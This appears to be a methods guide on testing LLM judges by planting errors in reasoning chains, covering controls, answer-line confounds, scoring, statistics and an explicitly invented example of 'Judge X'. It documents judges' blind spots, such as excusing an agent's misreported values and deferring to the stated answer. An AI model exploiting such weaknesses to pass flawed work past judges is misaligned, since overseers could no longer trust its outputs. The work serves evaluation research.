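In her tests, when the judges could already see the tools' responses, adding the agent's reasoning did not improve their overall performance, and it lowered their net discrimination on misreported values by 18 points. In a review of 40 runs that judges had wrongly called safe, nine explanations mentioned that a value contradicted the record, but the judges excused it, as some did with the circular solution about the matchbox vehicles.

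The detection rates probably do not apply to reasoning chains. An agent's record contains evidence that the agent did not write, such as a laboratory result, and a judge can check the agent's claims against it. Adding this evidence to a list of the agent's actions raised the judges' net discrimination by 39 points. In a mathematical solution, the judge has only the problem and the solver's own steps, so it has to work out the correct value itself.

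## How should a planted-error test be designed?

A good test changes one thing at a time, so that a fall in the pass rate can only come from the planted error. The steps below are in the order an experimenter would take them.

### Start from chains that people have checked

Many solutions with right answers contain errors, as the labels in ProcessBench show. If one of them is used as a clean control, a judge that correctly rejects it is marked as raising a false alarm. Mittal and Arike avoided this by using only chains in which people had approved every step. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* started from solutions with right answers, so some of its controls may have contained errors.

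Reasoning chains that people have already checked tend to be public, so the judge may have seen the original versions in training. New problems are safer, but someone has to check their solutions. The audit of CoT-Pass@k partly avoided the training problem by using a Turkish olympiad held on 16 May 2026, after every model in the study had been released.

### Build every version from the same chain

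Each chain should appear in separate versions with zero, one, two, three, and at least four errors. The versions should be nested, so that the two-error version keeps the error from the one-error version and adds another. Each chain then serves as its own control, because a hard problem or an odd writing style affects all its versions equally. The versions with more errors matter because judges with very different weaknesses can have the same pass rate on chains with one error.

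Researchers should add the errors to each chain in a different random order, so that the effect of the number of errors is not confused with how easy each error is to see. The judge should read each version in a new conversation, since it could otherwise find the error by comparing two versions.

### Give the control as many new sentences

The control needs as many new sentences as the corrupted version, all of them true, because Tu and colleagues found that added sentences can lower the pass rate even when they are true. The easiest way to do this is to put four new sentences into every version and vary only how many are false.

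The new sentences should also be part of the argument, unlike remarks about oceans and bones. A short solution to the pencil problem might read: "The boxes hold 4 × 12 pencils. After the teacher hands out 18, 30 are left." After the first sentence, the experimenter can add "That makes 48" for the control and "That makes 46" for the corrupted version. The added sentences differ by one digit, and in the corrupted version, the 30 no longer follows from the sentence before it.

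Altering existing steps doesn't make the chain longer, but the new wording may stand out. To control for this, an experimenter can reword the same steps without changing what they claim. Mittal and Arike instead compared their rewritten steps with untouched originals, and they acknowledge that surface cues may have revealed some errors.

### Cross the reasoning with the answer

The test should pair both sound and flawed steps with both right and wrong answers. When the steps are flawed and the answer is wrong, the chain should use the wrong value consistently, as in the audit of CoT-Pass@k. This shows whether the judge scores a chain higher because it agrees with the answer.

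*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) used the same four combinations on models that read a worked solution and then answered the question themselves. The table shows how often they answered correctly.

| Solution the model read | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right steps, right answer | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong steps, right answer | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right steps, wrong answer | 40% | 35.3% |
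| Wrong steps, wrong answer | 2% | 4.7% |

The stated answer mattered far more than the steps. But the steps still had some influence, because when they were right, judges still accepted more than a third of the cases with a wrong answer line. A test with only the first and last rows would not have shown either effect.

### Keep the answer line out of the way

Many solutions end with a sentence such as "The answer is 30." An experimenter who corrupts the end of a chain may corrupt that sentence too, and then mistake the effect of a wrong answer for the effect of a wrong step. Garcia calls this a format confound.

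When Garcia corrupted the first or middle third of solutions to school word problems, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy hardly changed. Corrupting the last third cut it from 97% to 21%, but most of that drop came from corrupting the final answer sentence rather than the steps before it. When Garcia removed only that sentence and corrupted the last third again, accuracy fell from 96% to 92%.

Garcia describes this as a 19-fold reduction, which is too precise. Of 300 problems, 18 went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, so the true drop could be from about 1 to 7 points. The main conclusion still holds, because even 7 points is far less than 76.

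A judge's response depends on where the answer appears as well as whether it appears. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer in 59% of cases when it was the last step of the solution, but in only 2% when it was in a header above the question. The effect was also smaller in the larger Qwen 2.5-32B, which followed a wrong final answer only 1% of the time.

Garcia's models answered questions rather than judging solutions, so these figures don't predict how a judge would behave. The confound could still affect a test of judges, because judges also respond to the stated answer.

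Garcia recommends three checks, which need small changes for judges:

- Compare the model's accuracy with and without the chain. For a judge, the experimenter can have it solve each problem before it sees any solution. This shows on which problems answer confirmation bias could affect its verdict.
- Record where the answer appears. A judge should also see a version that stops before the answer first appears, with the question of whether the steps so far are sound. This needs its own control, which stops at the same place.
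- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately. Errors in the answer line belong in a group of their own.

Cutting the answer line is safer than replacing it with other text, which can cause new problems. In one version, Garcia inserted a sentence about verifying the computation, and Qwen 2.5-7B then gave its answer with the wrong sign in 94 of 100 cases. A more neutral sentence reduced these errors, but accuracy with uncorrupted steps was still only 27.3%, compared with 60.6% for the original format.

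### Vary where the errors are and what depends on them

Mittal and Arike kept their errors away from the ends of the chain so that a judge could not succeed by checking only the first and last steps. This is sensible when a test reports a single average, but it leaves out positions where a judge might do best or worst. A larger test can plant errors throughout the chain and report the results for each third separately.

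The errors should include wrong values, conclusions that don't follow, invented facts and missing steps, because judges handle these very differently. Missing steps need a separate series of versions, since deleting a sentence shortens the chain.

The test should also include both errors that affect the argument and errors that don't. If a solution mentions the price of the pencils but never uses it, changing the price is harmless, while changing 48 to 46 breaks the calculation. A person can mark which later steps use each value. It takes less work to have a solver continue from the false sentence, as Lanham and colleagues did, and see whether its answer changes. But an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the error was harmless, because the solver may have corrected it.

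A judge that passes the harmless errors and rejects the others may be detecting both kinds but applying a lenient standard. The prompt should therefore specify whether a false statement that affects nothing is a reason to reject.

### Write the errors by program or by model

If a program plants the errors, as in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, anyone can rerun it and get the same edits. But such a program picks a number without regard to its role in the reasoning, and the paper acknowledges that this makes its edits less realistic.

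A language model can plant subtler mistakes, such as a rule that doesn't apply or an unsupported assumption. But it can also fail by writing a step that is still correct, or one so odd that any reader would notice it. Mittal and Arike defend their edits partly by reporting that all three judges caught about 80% of them. This is little evidence about the remaining 20%, where it is hardest to tell a judge's mistake from a failed edit.

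It is probably best to use both methods and report their results separately. Either way, people should confirm the errors. Two people who know the subject can read a mix of altered and unaltered sentences, without knowing which are which, and mark whether each sentence is wrong and whether the answer depends on it. A third person can settle disagreements. Errors still in dispute should form a separate group, because discarding them could remove the most difficult cases and make the LLM judges look better.

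A poor answer key can make a whole dataset unusable. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an outdated document. They first developed the test on Indian rules for rooftop solar power, but the answer key, which an AI assistant had helped to draft, failed their quality checks. They moved that dataset to an appendix and based their main results on internet standards, whose publisher records which documents have been replaced and by what.

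### Score the reason as well as the verdict

A judge can reject a corrupted chain for a reason other than the planted error. To measure this, Shah and colleagues asked the judge to list its findings with each verdict. Each finding had to name a document and give one reason from a fixed list, such as "replaced" or "content error".

The test used 48 standards that newer ones had replaced. The faulty answer cited the old standard, and the control cited the new one. The table shows how many of the 48 answers drew any finding, and how many drew a relevant one, when the judges could see a summary of both documents. For a faulty answer, the relevant finding was that a newer document had replaced the old one, and for a control, it was any claim that the document was out of date or not yet published.

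| Judge | Faulty, any finding | Faulty, relevant | Control, any finding | Control, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 46 | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 43 | 22 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 | 37 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 31 | 19 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 raised some objection to 19 of the 48 correct answers, but none concerned the error being tested. Its net discrimination is 40 points when every finding counts and 77 when only relevant ones do. Shah and colleagues suspect that their question caused many of the other objections, because it used the old document's title even when the answer cited the new one.

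Requiring the right reason can also lower a judge's score. In a pilot study, Gemini saw only the citation, without either document. It objected to all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason for only 11.

For reasoning chains, the experimenter should count a planted error as caught only if the judge's explanation matches it, as in *Tampered ML*. The experimenter should also report the judge's verdicts without this requirement, since a training pipeline acts on the verdict whatever the judge's reason.

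A fixed list of reasons is easy to score, but it can hide what a judge noticed. In another condition, Shah and colleagues gave the judges a register that wrongly listed 24 of the old standards as still in force. Gemini passed 23 of these without reporting a problem. When they added a reason for conflicts between the register and the documents, Gemini used it 14 times. A list for reasoning chains should therefore let the judge report a doubt that it cannot resolve.

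The same study shows how useful a closely matched control can be. Its "date controls" repeated the faulty answer word for word but moved the date in the question to before the document was replaced, which made the answer correct. In the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faulty answers but also wrongly flagged 43 of 48 date controls, so it was flagging old documents without checking the dates.

### Repeat some judgments and count the missing ones

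A judge may give different verdicts on the same chain, so the experimenter should run the judge several times on at least some chains. When Shah and colleagues accidentally ran one set of 72 prompts twice, 30 replies changed, but whether the judge caught the error changed in only one case. This suggests that their counts of caught errors would change little on a rerun, though the repeat covered only one judge and one condition.

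Repeated judgments of the same chain shouldn't be treated as independent. If a judge always repeats its verdict, judging each of 100 chains three times provides no more information than judging each once, and treating the 300 judgments as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of 1.7. The experimenter should choose a rule for combining the judgments of each chain, such as a majority vote, before seeing the results. For a fixed budget, testing more chains usually gives a more precise estimate than judging each chain more times.

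A judge may reach its token limit before giving a verdict, and how often this happens can depend on which model wrote the solutions. In the audit of CoT-Pass@k, Gemma-4-26B failed to finish 33% to 54% of its judgments of Qwen3.5's competition solutions, but only 2% to 14% of its judgments of competition solutions from its own model family. If a planted error makes a judge write more, missing verdicts may be more common for the corrupted versions. Counting missing verdicts as rejections would then make this difference look like error detection.

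A high token limit prevents most missing verdicts. For the rest, the experimenter can calculate the results twice, first counting missing verdicts as rejections and then as acceptances. If the conclusion changes, the experimenter has to run the test again with a higher limit.

### Compare the verdicts in pairs

Each pass rate needs an interval that shows how uncertain it is. The simplest formula breaks down near 0% and 100%, where it gives an interval that is too narrow. The Wilson interval works better. For a pass rate p from n chains, its ends are

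(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Claude's 0 relevant findings on 48 controls give an interval from 0% to 7.4%, whereas the simple formula gives 0% to 0%, as if the rate were certain.

Intervals for separate pass rates don't use the fact that both versions come from the same chain. McNemar's test does. It ignores the chains that get the same verdict twice and compares two counts:

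- b, the chains that the judge accepts as controls and rejects with the error
- c, the chains that it rejects as controls and accepts with the error

Net discrimination is (b − c)/n. If the error had no effect, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates the probability that b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts. Six changes in the same direction give p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Five give p = 0.063, so fewer than six changed verdicts can never produce a significant result at that threshold.

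Testing many judges or error counts makes it more likely that a result will look significant by chance. The experimenter should name the main comparison in advance and correct the p-values of the others for multiple testing. Shah and colleagues used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next by m − 1 and so on. They also recorded their hypotheses before the main runs, but in a private repository, which is weaker evidence than a public registration.

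### How many chains?

The number of chains depends on the size of the drop and on how often verdicts change in the wrong direction. Let s be the share of all chains whose verdict changes and d the drop in the pass rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the approximate number is

n = (1.96√s + 0.84√(s − d²))² / d²

| Verdicts that turn to reject | Verdicts that turn to accept | Drop | Chains needed |
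|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2% | 10 points | 108 |
| 20% | 10% | 10 points | 234 |
| 6% | 3% | 3 points | 783 |

The first row has s = 0.14 and d = 0.10. With a less consistent judge, as in the second row, detecting the same drop takes more than twice as many chains. The audit of CoT-Pass@k used 720 solutions, nearly enough to detect the 3-point drop in the last row. The exact McNemar test is slightly more conservative than this formula, so adding a few chains is wise.

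The results of a small test can also depend heavily on which errors it contains. In the pilot by Shah and colleagues, Claude missed 1 of the 11 errors it had caught from the documents alone when it was given the faulty register. In the main run, it missed 8 of 17. Shah and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the choice of documents, and they call comparisons between judges on sets of this size provisional.

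### What to report

The table lists the information a reader needs to interpret a planted-error test. The last column begins an example, with invented figures, in which an experimenter tests an imaginary model called Judge X.

| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Chains | Source, length, who checked them | 120 solutions to new word problems, 8 to 15 steps each; two people approved every step |
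| Judge | Version, full prompt, token limit | Judge X; told to reject any solution with a false or unsupported step; 16,000 tokens |
| Judge's own ability | Share of the problems it solves | 112 of 120 |
| Errors | Who wrote them, kinds, positions, what depends on them | Four per chain in random places and order; half written by a program, half by a model; a later step uses every one |
| Human check | How many edits people confirmed | 468 of 480; the other 12 rewritten and checked again |
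| Controls | What each corrupted version is compared with | The same chain with four true sentences |
| Scoring | Verdict, reason, treatment of missing verdicts | Both scores; a missing verdict counts as a rejection, then as an acceptance |
| Repeats | How many, and how often verdicts agree | 40 chains with one error judged three times; same verdict each time for 35 |
| Main test | The comparison chosen in advance | Four true sentences against one false, exact McNemar test |

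### The invented test of Judge X

The experimenter expects a 10-point drop and uses 120 chains, a few more than the 108 from the formula. Every version except the original has four added sentences. "No answer" means the chain stops before the answer first appears. The last column gives the pass rate with its Wilson interval, counting missing verdicts as rejections.

| Version (invented data) | Accepts | Rejects | No verdict | Pass rate, % |
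|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 114 | 5 | 1 | 95.0 (89.5–97.7) |
| Four true sentences | 108 | 10 | 2 | 90.0 (83.3–94.2) |
| One false | 93 | 22 | 5 | 77.5 (69.2–84.1) |
| Two false | 81 | 35 | 4 | 67.5 (58.7–75.2) |
| Three false | 75 | 41 | 4 | 62.5 (53.6–70.6) |
| Four false | 72 | 43 | 5 | 60.0 (51.1–68.3) |
| Four true, no answer | 105 | 12 | 3 | 87.5 (80.4–92.3) |
| One false, no answer | 84 | 31 | 5 | 70.0 (61.3–77.5) |
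| Four true, wrong answer | 12 | 105 | 3 | 10.0 (5.8–16.7) |
| Wrong answer throughout | 30 | 86 | 4 | 25.0 (18.1–33.4) |

One false sentence lowers the pass rate by 12.5 points compared with the control. Judge X accepts 18 chains only in the control version and 3 only in the version with the error (p = 0.0015). If the original chain had been the control, the drop would have been 17.5 points, 5 of which come from adding true sentences. Counting missing verdicts as acceptances makes the drop 10 points. Judge X therefore detects some errors but still accepts more than three quarters of the chains that contain one.

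The judge gives the right reason for 17 of its 22 rejections of chains with one false sentence. In the control, it wrongly objects to the matching true sentence once. Most of its successful rejections therefore come from finding the error. Of the 17 errors it identified, 4 are in the first third of the chain, 5 in the middle and 8 in the last, which is too few to conclude that position matters.

Judge X accepts 18 more solutions when the wrong answer runs through the whole chain than when only the last line is wrong. It accepts 22 solutions only in the first case and 4 only in the second (p = 0.0005), so agreement between chain and answer clearly influences it. One false sentence causes a drop of 12.5 points when the answer is present and 17.5 points when it is removed. Answer confirmation bias would predict this, but with 120 chains the 5-point difference could easily be chance.

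The pass rate seems to level off near 60%, which would happen if Judge X often skipped the steps. The results also fit an inattentive judge with an 11% chance of catching each error, whose pass rates would be 80%, 71%, 63% and 56%, all inside the intervals. The experimenter would need more chains, or more errors per chain, to tell these two explanations apart.
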